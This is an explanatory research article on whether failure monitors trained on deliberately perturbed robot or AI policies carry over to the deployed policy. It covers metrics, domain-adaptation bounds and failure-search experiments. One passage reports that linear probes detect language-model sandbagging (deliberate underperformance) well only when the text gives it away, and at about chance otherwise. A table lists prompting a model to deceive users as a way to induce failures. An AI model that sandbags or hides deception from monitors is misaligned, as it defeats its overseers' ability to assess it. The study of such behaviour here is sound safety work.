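# Do Failure Monitors Trained on Artificially Perturbed Policies Transfer to the Deployed Policy?

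## What is a failure monitor, and why train it on a perturbed policy?

A failure monitor is a model that watches an autonomous system and warns when it is failing or about to fail. The system may be a walking robot, an aircraft controller, a self-driving car, a cluster of servers or a language model that carries out tasks. After a warning, a backup controller can take over, the machine can stop, or a person can investigate. Developers usually train the monitor on examples of good and bad runs. Bad runs are scarce because a system worth deploying seldom fails, so developers often make the system fail on purpose and train the monitor on the result. Such a monitor may not recognise the failures that the system later produces on its own.

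A robot's *policy* is the rule that chooses its actions from what it observes. For a two-legged robot that walks around a warehouse and almost never falls, the policy might be a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands fifty times a second. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy, from a starting condition to an outcome. A *failure* is any violation of the system's specification, as in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020). What counts as a failure therefore depends on how the specification is written. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu et al., 2026), which studies humanoid robots doing flips, counts a fall when any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground. It doesn't count every large departure from the planned motion, because the robot often survives those.

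The *deployed policy* is the unaltered policy that will control the robot in the warehouse. A *perturbed policy* is a version that developers have altered to fail more often. A *natural failure* is one that the deployed policy produces when nothing has been altered, such as a fall after the robot catches its toe on a cable. An *induced failure* occurs because someone deliberately altered the policy, its inputs or its surroundings, for example when an engineer shoves the robot to test it and it falls.

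### The quantity that a monitor estimates

Behind the alarm is a probability. Write x for whatever information the monitor has. An ideal monitor would compute

f(x) = P(failure | x), with the deployed policy in control.

The outcome is uncertain even when x is fixed, because of sensor noise, small differences in the floor and any randomness in the policy. A real monitor is a trained approximation to f, and it raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold.

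Researchers differ in what they put into x. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use the starting condition, such as the shape of a racetrack, so the score is ready before the run begins. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, use the present state of a simulated walker and the terrain just ahead. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a drone monitor that takes a history of depth images. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes x from the activations inside the policy's own network. *ReAP* (2026) pairs two models, one that scores the current scene and one that scores what will follow if the robot carries out its next few actions.

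Most of the difficulty in training a failure monitor comes from having to predict failures under the deployed policy, because the same posture can be safe under one policy and unrecoverable under another. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tested predictors of whether a robot could stop without falling, under a policy built for stopping. A predictor that had learned the risk of falling under the walking policy had a false-positive rate of 51%, compared with 2 to 3% for predictors trained for the stopping policy. It caught up after being retrained on the stopping policy's outcomes, so the errors came from learning a different policy's failures rather than from the architecture. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, likewise had to retrain their fall predictor when they moved to a walking controller with a different gait.

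A monitor trained on a perturbed policy learns f for that policy rather than for the deployed one. Developers accept this mismatch because the deployed policy produces so few failures to learn from.

### Why natural failures are scarce

Suppose that the warehouse robot completes n runs without a fall. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05, so that n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

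p ≈ 3/n.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. Supporting a claim that the robot fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a fall. At a minute per run, that is 208 days of uninterrupted walking.

After those 208 days, the developers would have an upper bound on the failure rate but no examples of failure to train a monitor on. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, collecting a hundred falls takes about ten million runs, or 19 years. Simulation is faster, but failures can be just as rare there. One simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested failed once in 110,000 episodes. They also imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. By the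 3/n rule, that company would need about 300 million faultless miles to be confident that deployment was worthwhile.

Failures can also be scarce when the policy is bad, because runs on physical machines are slow and expensive. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a robot failed at more than half of its attempts on two tasks, but the monitors had at most 11 failures to train on for one task and 14 for the other.

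Some developers give up on failures and train monitors on successes alone. The others set about making failures common.

### How developers make failures common

The work of Meng and colleagues is a good specimen, and it happens to concern a walking robot. They began with a trained walking controller and looked at what made it fall on real hardware. They found six causes, and imitated each in simulation:

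- sensor noise at 2 to 10 times the level used in training;
- a sudden change in the torso's velocity, of up to 2 metres per second;
- a horizontal kick of 1 metre per second to the supporting foot, to imitate a slip;
- unfamiliar terrain with obstacles up to 15 centimetres high;
- a delay of up to 200 milliseconds between sensing and acting;
- altered joint stiffness and damping, with the robot's centre of mass shifted by 10 centimetres.

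Each run combined one to three of these, at frequencies that followed what the team had seen on hardware. The runs produced 81,920 trajectories. The team labelled these by time, counting the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. Training ignored the stretch in between, where a stumble turns into a fall at no definite moment. A small recurrent network then learned to tell the two labelled stretches apart.

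This is careful work, but the third item on the list shows how an artificial failure can differ from a natural one. A natural slip happens when the floor provides too little friction. The simulation instead gives the foot a sudden push and leaves the friction unchanged, so the robot's next step may be different.

Developers of other systems have other methods, and it helps to sort them by what they alter.

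| Method | What the developer alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on actions | The policy | Random offsets on every joint command |
| Noise on inputs | The input | Sensor readings with several times the usual error |
| Early checkpoints | The policy | A copy of the network saved before training finished |
| Adversarial disturbances | Usually the surroundings | A search algorithm that looks for the pushes most likely to topple the robot |
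| Edited demonstrations | The recorded actions, which take the policy's place | A recording of a good grasp, changed so that the gripper closes too soon |
| Injected software faults | The program or machine, which may contain the policy or surround it | A deleted line of code, a corrupted value in memory, a lost message |
| Prompting a language model | The input | An instruction to deceive the user |
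| Retraining a language model | The policy | Further training on examples of misbehaviour |

Such methods do produce failures. Ju and colleagues ran a simulated front flip with random disturbances at one, two and four times the scale used in training, and the success rate fell from 100% to 86% to 15%. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid never fell when undisturbed. It fell in 12% of trials with pushes lasting up to 0.3 seconds, and in 35% with heavy sensor noise and blackouts but no pushes.

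These perturbations cause falls in different ways, however. A push puts the robot in a state it would rarely reach on its own, but doesn't change how the policy reacts. Sensor noise corrupts the information the policy reacts to. An early checkpoint changes the reactions themselves, because it is a less competent version of the policy.

### Prediction, detection and rate estimation

Writers on this subject use "failure prediction" for several different jobs. A monitor *predicts* a failure when it gives a high score while the outcome is still open, perhaps before the run has started. It *detects* a failure when it recognises one that is already under way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, only detects failures.

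A detector that fires a few tenths of a second before impact lets a robot protect its head, which is what Meng and colleagues wanted, but it's not much use for avoiding the fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* tested a detector of that type on the stopping task. In one setting, the detector diverted 39% of the stop attempts that would have failed, while estimators that assessed beforehand whether a stop was feasible diverted 96%.

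The third job, *estimating the failure rate*, concerns the policy as a whole and needs no alarm. The rate is the average of f(x) over the starting conditions that occur in use. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats estimating it as a separate topic from runtime monitoring. The two are easy to confuse because a learned approximation to f can serve both. Uesato and colleagues built their approximation to search for failures and estimate their rate. Success at those tasks is only indirect evidence that the same model would make a good alarm.

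### Scoring a monitor

*Recall* is the share of failures that the monitor flags. Farid and colleagues count a failure as flagged if at least one alarm comes before it happens. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs with at least one alarm. Both measures count whole runs. Meng and colleagues instead report a false-alarm rate of 0.06% of individual stable states, and their predictor makes a new prediction fifty times a second. If its errors were independent, that would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Errors probably cluster, which would make the per-run rate lower than this implies, but that rate can't be calculated from the 0.06% alone.

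A false-alarm rate also depends on both the monitor and the policy. Feng and colleagues' monitor never triggered during undisturbed walking by the healthy policy. With degraded sensing, it triggered in 93% of trials, although only 35% of such trials ended in a fall when no monitor intervened. Part of this gap is deliberate, because the monitor is designed to flag unfamiliar states as dangerous.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and it is very hard to keep high when failures are rare. For their simulated walker, Bai and colleagues report a model that identifies 93% of the critical samples and 92% of the harmless ones. But their training data held about 15,600 harmless samples for every critical one, and at that ratio the model would raise roughly 1,400 false alarms for each true one. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because if the robot falls in one run out of 100,000, a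 monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

Unlike these measures, *AUROC* does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimate is very uncertain when there are few failures. On the task with 14 failures, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had an AUROC of 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.90. Run length can also inflate AUROC. A robot that fails to pick something up often keeps trying until time runs out, whereas a successful run ends early, so any score that rises over time will separate the two. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a study in which a simple counter reached an AUROC of 1.000 and a monitor of task progress dropped from 0.979 to 0.637 with a control for early exposure.

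The last measure is *calibration*. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often runs fail, so that one in five of the runs it scores at 0.2 fails. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor can rank runs well even if every score is ten times too high. Training on perturbed data makes this error likely because the perturbed policy fails much more often than the deployed policy. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents typically overestimates the probability of failure.

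A single recall figure can also hide differences between *failure modes*, groups of failures that share a cause and unfold in the same way. The monitor with the AUROC of 0.70 caught 8 of the 14 failures, including all six attempts that went wrong at the second of two cups but none of the four that went wrong at the first.

### Which failures should count

Suppose now that a developer has trained a monitor on a perturbed policy and fixed its threshold at τ. There are two recalls to consider:

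induced recall = P(score ≥ τ | the perturbed policy fails)

natural recall = P(score ≥ τ | the deployed policy fails)

Induced recall is easy to measure. The developer sets aside some of the perturbed runs and tests the monitor on those; Meng and colleagues held out 16,384. The warehouse owner, however, needs to know the natural recall and the false-alarm rate on the deployed policy's ordinary successful runs. A high score on held-out induced failures does not show that these are good enough to rely on.

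Even a modest change in how failures arise can raise a monitor's false-positive rate. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested a monitor for a standing robot whose training failures all came from pushes to the centre of the back. The false-positive rate was 0 on further pushes of that kind, 0.08 on pushes to 16 points around the body, and 0.13 on pushes from the side. Fine-tuning on a few hundred side pushes brought the rate back almost to zero. The robot, its controller and the general method of knocking it over were the same throughout. Falls that nobody caused could make a larger difference than moving the push from the back to the side did.

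Direct measurement is difficult because natural failures are scarce, which is also why developers perturb the policy. Ju and colleagues tested their predictor on a physical robot in 13 side flips, of which five failed, and it classified all 13 correctly. With so few trials, the exact calculation behind the 3/n rule is needed. It shows that no false alarms in eight successes is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 31%, and catching all five failures is compatible with a recall as low as 55%. Feng and colleagues had thousands of simulated trials, but their healthy policy never fell when left alone, so they had no natural failures on which to test the monitor.

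## Under what conditions should the monitor transfer?

A developer who can't measure natural recall needs another reason to expect it to be high. The most plausible one is that the deployed policy fails in the same kinds of situation as the perturbed policy, only less often. A monitor that had learned to recognise those situations would then work for both policies, apart from a correction for how often the deployed policy falls in them. Whether the two policies fail in the same kinds of situation depends on what the perturbation changed besides the number of failures.

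### What the perturbation changes

Training data record the states a policy visits and the outcomes that follow. Perturbing the policy usually changes both. It can also leave some kinds of failure out of the data and add clues that will be absent after deployment.

Transfer depends first on which states the training data cover. Noise on the joint commands makes the warehouse robot sway, so the data are full of postures that lean 15 degrees or more. The deployed policy hardly ever leans that far. Its rare falls begin when the robot is walking upright and catches a toe under a cable. The training data contain few such moments, so the monitor may judge them poorly even if it is excellent at judging steep leans.

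The chance of failure can differ between the two policies even in a state that both visit. Suppose the robot leans 10 degrees. The deployed policy steps sideways and recovers 999 times in 1,000, while the noisy policy often misplaces the robot's foot and the robot falls one time in five. A monitor trained on the noisy runs gives this state a score of 0.2, but the deployed policy's chance of falling is 0.001. Such monitors usually overestimate the risk, but they can also underestimate it. For example, an early checkpoint that shuffles slowly might stay upright on a wet floor where the faster deployed policy slips.

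A failure mode missing from the training data is harder to notice. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to judge whether a humanoid could make an emergency stop without falling or hitting anything, then altered the simulator's physics. Changes to joint damping and motor gains made almost no difference. With higher floor friction, however, feet that would have slipped a little now gripped, and the robot tipped over them. The share of states that were unsafe rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. If the monitor caught the old kinds of failure as often as before, these figures imply that it caught only about 6% of the additional ones. That is close to the 8.5% of safe states it wrongly flagged, which would mean it scored the new failures much as it scored safe states.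 Its accuracy on safe states barely changed, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

An unfamiliar failure can also make a monitor misjudge when the failure will happen. The monitor that Prabhakaran and colleagues trained on pushes to the back estimates the time until the robot hits the ground. Its inputs described only forward and backward motion. For falls one to two seconds away, its estimates were correct 95% of the time on pushes like those in training, but 57% of the time when the pushes came straight at 16 points around the body. For falls less than a second away, its largest error grew from 0.09 to 1.79 seconds. A backup controller that relied on these estimates could start too late.

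The monitor may also learn to detect marks left by the perturbation instead of signs of failure. Suppose the developer takes all the failures from noisy runs and all the successes from clean ones. Noisy runs have jittery joint commands, so a monitor that only detects jitter would score an AUROC of 1 on held-out data. It would catch no natural failures, because the deployed policy doesn't jitter when it falls. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the term *shortcut* for rules like this, which do well on the standard test but don't carry over to harder conditions.

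Including noisy runs that succeeded makes the monitor much less likely to treat jitter as a sign of failure, because jitter at a fixed noise level barely predicts the outcome. With several noise levels, jitter predicts failure again, though more weakly, because the noisiest runs fail most often. The successful runs must also be labelled as successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling every perturbed run a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, shrank the gap between a robot model's scores for successful and failing actions to 0.103, compared with 0.282 under the true labels.

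The same problem occurs in language models. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes detected sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, with an AUROC of 0.89 when the text could contain evidence of it, such as a system prompt that asked for it. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance. The two figures come from different models, which may account for part of the drop, but filtering out the textual evidence alone lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across the study's settings.

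### When the ranking of situations survives

Uesato and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a monitor might transfer despite an enormous difference in failure rates. Suppose that the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, policy) = g(x) h(policy),

where g measures how dangerous the situation is and h measures how fragile the policy is. Here is the model with some invented numbers for the warehouse robot:

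| Situation | g(x) | Noisy policy, h = 0.01 | Deployed policy, h = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Ramp | 10 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Wet ramp | 50 | 50% | 0.05% |

A monitor trained on the noisy policy learns the probabilities in the third column, each of which is a thousand times too high for the deployed policy. But multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change their order, so the monitor still ranks the wet ramp above the dry ramp and the dry ramp above the flat floor. Any threshold on the monitor's probabilities divides the situations the same way as a threshold a thousand times lower on the correct ones.

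The noisy policy also makes g much easier to learn. If the monitor needs a fixed number of failures to reach a given accuracy, as Uesato and colleagues assume, it reaches that accuracy a thousand times faster on the noisy policy. The deployed policy's h remains hard to learn, but this doesn't matter for finding failures or estimating their rate, because the search picks whichever situation scores highest and the estimate divides out any constant factor.

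If the monitor is used as an alarm, the way the developer sets the threshold matters. A rule that stops the robot whenever its predicted chance of falling exceeds 5% would stop it on every dry ramp, where the true risk is one in 10,000. The developer can avoid this by running the deployed policy and choosing the threshold that flags, say, 1% of its successful runs. This requires no natural failures, and successful runs are plentiful.

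The product can't hold exactly for a monitor that scores a run in progress. If the noisy policy is a thousand times more fragile, the deployed policy's chance of failure is the noisy policy's divided by 1,000, so it can never exceed 0.001. But a robot that has already tipped past the point of recovery will fall under either policy. The model therefore suits monitors that score the starting condition, like the one built by Uesato and colleagues, better than monitors that watch the last second before a fall. The ranking still holds under a weaker condition, that whenever one situation is riskier than another under the noisy policy, it is also riskier under the deployed policy.

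Different failure modes can break even that condition. Suppose the robot can trip, which we can call mode A, or lose its balance, mode B. Each mode has its own pattern of dangerous situations, and the perturbation affects each by its own factor. For small probabilities, the total is roughly

f(x, policy) = g_A(x) h_A(policy) + g_B(x) h_B(policy).

Suppose the noisy policy falls on 2% of its encounters with a cable and 20% of its encounters with a ramp, while the deployed policy falls on 0.05% and 0.01%. The noise has multiplied the risk of tripping on the cable by 40 and the risk of losing balance on the ramp by 2,000. The ramp is ten times as dangerous as the cable for the noisy policy but a fifth as dangerous for the deployed one. A monitor that has perfectly learned the noisy policy's risks will therefore rank the two in the wrong order for the deployed policy. If the noise had multiplied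 both risks by the same factor, the sum would have reduced to the simple product and the ranking would have been right.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the deployed policy fails in ways that are nothing like the weaker agents' failures. In their experiments, they assume that an agent fails in related ways early and late in training.

### How a change in the mix of failures lowers recall

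A monitor can do very well in testing and still miss most natural failures, even when its training data include every failure mode. Suppose the perturbed policy fails in 5% of runs, and 2% of those failures are trips and 98% are losses of balance. The deployed policy fails in 0.01% of runs, and 80% of its failures are trips. The monitor catches 95% of losses of balance but only 30% of trips, which were rare in its training data. Its threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on both policies.

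| Per million runs | Perturbed policy | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trips (mode A) | 1,000 | 80 |
| Trips caught | 300 | 24 |
| Losses of balance (mode B) | 49,000 | 20 |
| Losses of balance caught | 46,550 | 19 |
| Overall recall | 94% | 43% |
| False alarms | 9,500 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 83% | 0.4% |

The monitor's recall for each failure mode is the same in both columns, and only the mix of modes changes. The fall in overall recall is the change in the share of trips, 78 percentage points, times the difference between the two modes' recalls, 65 percentage points, or about 51 points. So overall recall carries over if the perturbed policy produces the modes in their natural proportions, or if the monitor is equally good at detecting all of them. Here the perturbation made trips 12.5 times as common and losses of balance 2,450 times as common. If it had multiplied both by 500, the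 overall failure rate would still have been 5%, but the held-out test would have shown a recall of 43% and the developer would have known about the problem.

Precision, by contrast, collapsed because the deployed policy rarely fails. Even if recall had stayed at 94%, precision would have fallen to 0.9%, and perfect recall would have brought it only to 1%. For half of the alarms to be right at a recall of 43%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.004%. Better training failures wouldn't achieve this unless they also helped the monitor recognise ordinary successes.

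One proposed way to correct the mix is importance weighting, which gives underrepresented examples more influence. It requires some idea of the natural proportions, and a developer with no examples of natural failures doesn't know that 80% of them are trips. The developer can instead report recall for each mode separately. In this example, natural recall must lie between 30% and 95% whatever the mix, so the recall for the worst mode is a lower bound. That bound holds only if no mode is missing and induced trips look like natural ones in the monitor's inputs, which may not be true of trips that an engineer simulates by kicking the foot.

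### Resuming the deployed policy

Where a simulator is available, developers can repair one part of the mismatch directly. They use the noise only to bring the robot into an unusual state, and let the deployed policy decide what happens next:

1. Run the robot with noise and save its complete state at various moments.
2. Restore a saved state, switch the noise off and let the deployed policy continue until the robot falls or finishes.
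3. Label the saved state with that outcome and train the monitor on it.

In the earlier example of a 10-degree lean, the monitor would now learn that the chance of a fall is 0.001 instead of 0.2.

Sun and colleagues use a similar method for emergency stops. An ordinary task policy brings the robot into a state, and a fixed stopping policy takes over. They label each state by whether the robot then reaches a stable stance without a fall or collision. They run the stops in simulation because a physical humanoid can't be reset to an arbitrary moment in mid-stride. It would have to walk into each state afresh, and the failures could wreck it. To keep the states realistic, they record 40 runs on a real robot and replay the recorded states in the simulator.

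One continuation per state can be enough to train the monitor. A continuation from state x fails with probability f(x), so a single label gives little information about f(x). But a monitor trained with the usual cross-entropy objective minimises its average loss by predicting the proportion of failures among similar states, which is f(x).

Relabelling also weakens the jitter shortcut. Once the noise has stopped, it can affect the outcome only through the state it left the robot in, so evidence of earlier jitter adds nothing for a monitor that receives the complete state. But many monitors receive only part of the state. A single camera image, for instance, doesn't show how fast the robot's torso is moving. If noise makes the torso move faster than usual, robots that look the same in the image will fall more often in the training data than in the warehouse, even though the deployed policy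 was in control for every label.

The method's drawback is that correct labels make failures scarce again. Of 100,000 saved states with a 10-degree lean, the noisy policy would have fallen from 20,000, but the deployed policy falls from only 100. That is still a hundred times as many falls as a policy that falls once in 100,000 runs would produce, but the developer will be tempted to apply more noise and save states closer to the ground, which the deployed policy is least likely to visit.

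Relabelling does not change which states the data contain. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015), from a neighbouring field, shows how serious this can be. It studies methods that train a policy by having one policy bring the system to a state (the *roll-in*) and another finish the run to determine the label (the *roll-out*). It proves that if a reference policy does the roll-in, there are problems on which the learner makes almost no avoidable errors on its training examples and still performs badly in use, whichever policy does the roll-out. In the paper's counterexamples, the roll-in never produces a training example at one particular state, so the learned policy has not been taught what to do when it reaches that state on its own.

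Chang and colleagues' reference policy visited states that were too good, whereas a noisy policy tends to visit states that are too bad. In both cases, the learner gets no data on some of the states it will face later. If noise always makes the robot fall on open floor, the monitor will never see the robot catch its toe under a cable and can't learn to predict that failure, however carefully the data are labeled. Chang and colleagues recommend a roll-in by the learned policy. For a failure monitor, the equivalent is a roll-in by the deployed policy, but its failures are scarce, which is the problem the noise was meant to solve.

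Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that the choice of states matters as much in practice. A monitor trained on 7,212 labelled states from 30 simulated runs had 78.3% accuracy on unsafe states. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs, sampled more densely where earlier versions of the monitor had made large errors. Evenly spaced sampling from 54 runs reached 89.2% but needed 12,564 labels. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the additional runs, which took the robot through more varied states, rather than from the method of choosing which states to label.

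### What learning theory can guarantee

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) is the standard theoretical treatment of this problem. It covers a classifier trained on data from a *source domain* (here, the perturbed policy's runs) and used in a *target domain* (the deployed policy's runs). Its first theorem says that the classifier's error in the target domain is at most the sum of its error in the source domain, the difference between the two distributions of inputs, and the average difference between the two labelling rules. For the monitor, the second term is the difference in which states the two policies visit, and the third is the difference in their chances of failure from the same state.

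Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference in labelling to be small. In their example, a spam filter learns from the email of a group of current users and then has to work for a new user, and people mostly agree about what is spam. For a failure monitor, the difference may not be small, because changing the policy changes the correct label. Relabelling can bring the difference close to zero when the monitor receives the complete state.

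The first theorem is hard to use because nobody can estimate the difference between two arbitrary distributions reliably from samples. A second theorem replaces it with a difference that matters only to the kind of classifier in use. Let m be a monitor that either raises an alarm or doesn't, chosen from some class of possible monitors. Let ε_pert(m) and ε_dep(m) be the shares of perturbed and deployed runs that it misjudges. Leaving out a term for finite samples, the bound is

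ε_dep(m) ≤ ε_pert(m) + ½d + λ.

Two monitors may disagree on a different share of perturbed runs than of deployed runs. The *divergence* d is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of monitors in the class. The remaining term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_pert + ε_dep, that any single monitor in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let m* be the monitor that achieves λ. On deployed runs, m can be wrong only where m* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_dep(m) is at most ε_dep(m*) plus their disagreement rate. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on perturbed runs. On perturbed runs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_pert(m) + ε_pert(m*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

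The bound's main attraction is that the developer can estimate the divergence without any natural failures. Ben-David and colleagues calculate a simpler version of d by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, this simpler divergence is zero. If it misclassifies 10% of each kind, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. The d in the bound is at least as large, provided that the class of monitors includes one that never raises an alarm, so the bound on the error is at least 80%, which is too high to be useful. A large bound doesn't imply a large error, however. Jitter would let the classifier separate the runs perfectly, which would make the bound useless even for a monitor that ignored jitter and transferred well.

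Rare failures cause more trouble. The bound limits the total error, and a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.01% of the deployed runs in the two-mode example. If p is the natural failure rate, missed failures alone contribute p(1 − recall) to the error, so

recall ≥ 1 − ε_dep/p.

The bound constrains recall only if the developer can show that ε_dep is below p, or 0.0001. In the example, the monitor already misjudges about 1.3% of perturbed runs, more than a hundred times p, before the other terms are added. The omitted finite-sample term would add to this. Even for the simplest monitors, such as a threshold on one sensor reading, the developer would need about 90 billion runs of each kind to reduce that term to 0.0001 at 95% confidence. Applying the bound to failures alone would make it a bound on recall, but estimating the divergence would then require a sample of natural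 failures.

The term λ is hard to estimate for a similar reason. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires at least some labelled data from the target domain. λ can also be small even if no monitor in the class can recognise a natural failure. In the two-mode example, the silent monitor has a combined error of 5.01%, so λ can be no larger than that.

Developers can reduce the divergence, the one term they can measure, by training the monitor on features that look the same under both policies. This would help to remove jitter. But *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that if the two domains have very different proportions of each label, making the features indistinguishable forces a large combined error. In the two-mode example, a monitor that receives identically distributed features must raise alarms equally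 often under both policies. If it raises them on 5% of runs, which is the perturbed policy's failure rate, at least 4.99% of the deployed policy's runs end in false alarms. Lowering the alarm rate to the deployed policy's failure rate of 0.01% means the monitor catches at most one in 500 of the induced failures it was trained to recognise.

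## Does learning from weaker and noisier agents work?

Theory can't guarantee that a monitor will transfer, so the case for transfer has to rest on experiments. The main line of experiments began in 2018 at DeepMind with Uesato and colleagues, who worked on *agents*, policies that learn by trial and error. Training an agent produces many perturbed policies, because the agent starts out incompetent and improves, and many training methods add noise to its actions so that it tries new things. It fails often along the way, and logging those failures takes almost no extra work.

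### From training log to predictor

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the driving task, an agent steers a racing car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, an agent has to keep a human-like body standing from a random initial pose and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres.

For every training run, the team recorded the starting condition x, a code θ describing the agent at that moment, and whether the run failed. The code gives the fraction of training completed and, for the humanoid, the amount of noise on the actions. A neural network then learned to estimate

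f(x, θ) = P(failure | x, θ).

The developer scores a starting condition for the finished agent by setting θ to the end of training with no noise. The log has few failures at that setting, so the network has to extrapolate from weaker and noisier versions of the agent. This works only if the same starting conditions are dangerous for all versions of the agent. The team left out the early part of training, when the agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

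These perturbations are mild. The humanoid's noise levels started at zero, so the log included noise-free runs by agents very close to the finished one. The driving agent differed a little more between training and testing. It trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, and it chose its actions partly at random during training but not during testing.

### Searching for failures

The search for a failure of the finished agent takes four steps:

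1. Draw n starting conditions at random (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses).
2. Score them all with the predictor, which is far cheaper than simulating them.
3. Run the agent from the one with the highest score.
4. If the agent succeeds, go back to step 1 with a fresh draw.

With a perfect predictor, the best strategy would be to run the riskiest starting condition repeatedly. A learned predictor may be wrong about which condition is riskiest, so the fresh draws spread the search over many conditions. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task, and the table gives the median number of runs needed to find a failure.

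| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying training failures | No failures found | 10,000 |
| Search with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up over random testing | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the median humanoid, random testing would have taken 77 hours to find one failure, while the search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

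A further experiment shows that the ranking was good. When the team drew ten times as many candidates in step 1, the median number of runs needed fell to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid. With a larger draw, the search runs only the starting conditions with the most extreme scores, which would not have helped if those scores had mostly been errors.

Replaying old failures seems a simpler way to use the same log, and it beat random testing for most of the humanoids. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle every pose that had once made it fall, although it still fell from others. Replay can't find those other poses because it only repeats starting conditions already in the log. On the driving task, the training tracks were harder than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the tracks on which the agent had crashed could occur in the test, and the finished agent drove all of them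 without crashing. Unlike replay, the predictor can generalise from old failures to tracks and poses that the agent has never met.

### Estimating the failure rate

The same predictor can speed up an estimate of how often the agent fails. The method is a form of importance sampling, which tests risky cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so:

1. Draw a starting condition x at random.
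2. Accept it with probability √f(x), or else draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After T runs, divide the total by T and multiply by the average of √f over a large random sample of starting conditions, which requires no simulation.

Dividing by √f(x) cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average even with a poor predictor, as long as f(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail. A poor predictor does make the estimate noisier.

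The square root is there because the outcome is partly random even when x is fixed. Let p(x) be the natural probability of x and q(x) the probability with which the procedure tests it. When the predictor is exact, the variance of the estimate depends on q only through the sum over x of

p(x)² f(x) / q(x).

This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A pose that is 100 times as risky as another then gets ten times as many tests relative to how often it occurs. If every starting condition carries some risk, using f(x) instead of its square root gives exactly the same variance as random testing. It produces many more failures, but the few from low-risk starting conditions have very large weights, which cancel the benefit.

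Random testing needed 11,000 driving runs and 510,000 humanoid runs to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. The estimator needed 750 and 15,000, about 14 and 34 times fewer. The search improved on random testing by much more, because it can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to account for all failures.

The estimator also helped choose between saved versions of a humanoid. In 500,000 random runs spread over 50 versions, 36 of the versions never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the estimator was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not the best. For the humanoid searches, the team therefore tested whichever version of each agent the estimator rated most reliable.

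### How many natural failures would an alarm have caught?

Uesato and colleagues did not build an alarm. Their predictor can't react to events during a run, and they never set a threshold and counted the failures above it. They inferred from the estimator's reliability that the predictor covers all kinds of failure. If the predictor had badly underrated some dangerous poses, the estimator would have tested them rarely and given them very large weights, and its results would have varied widely.

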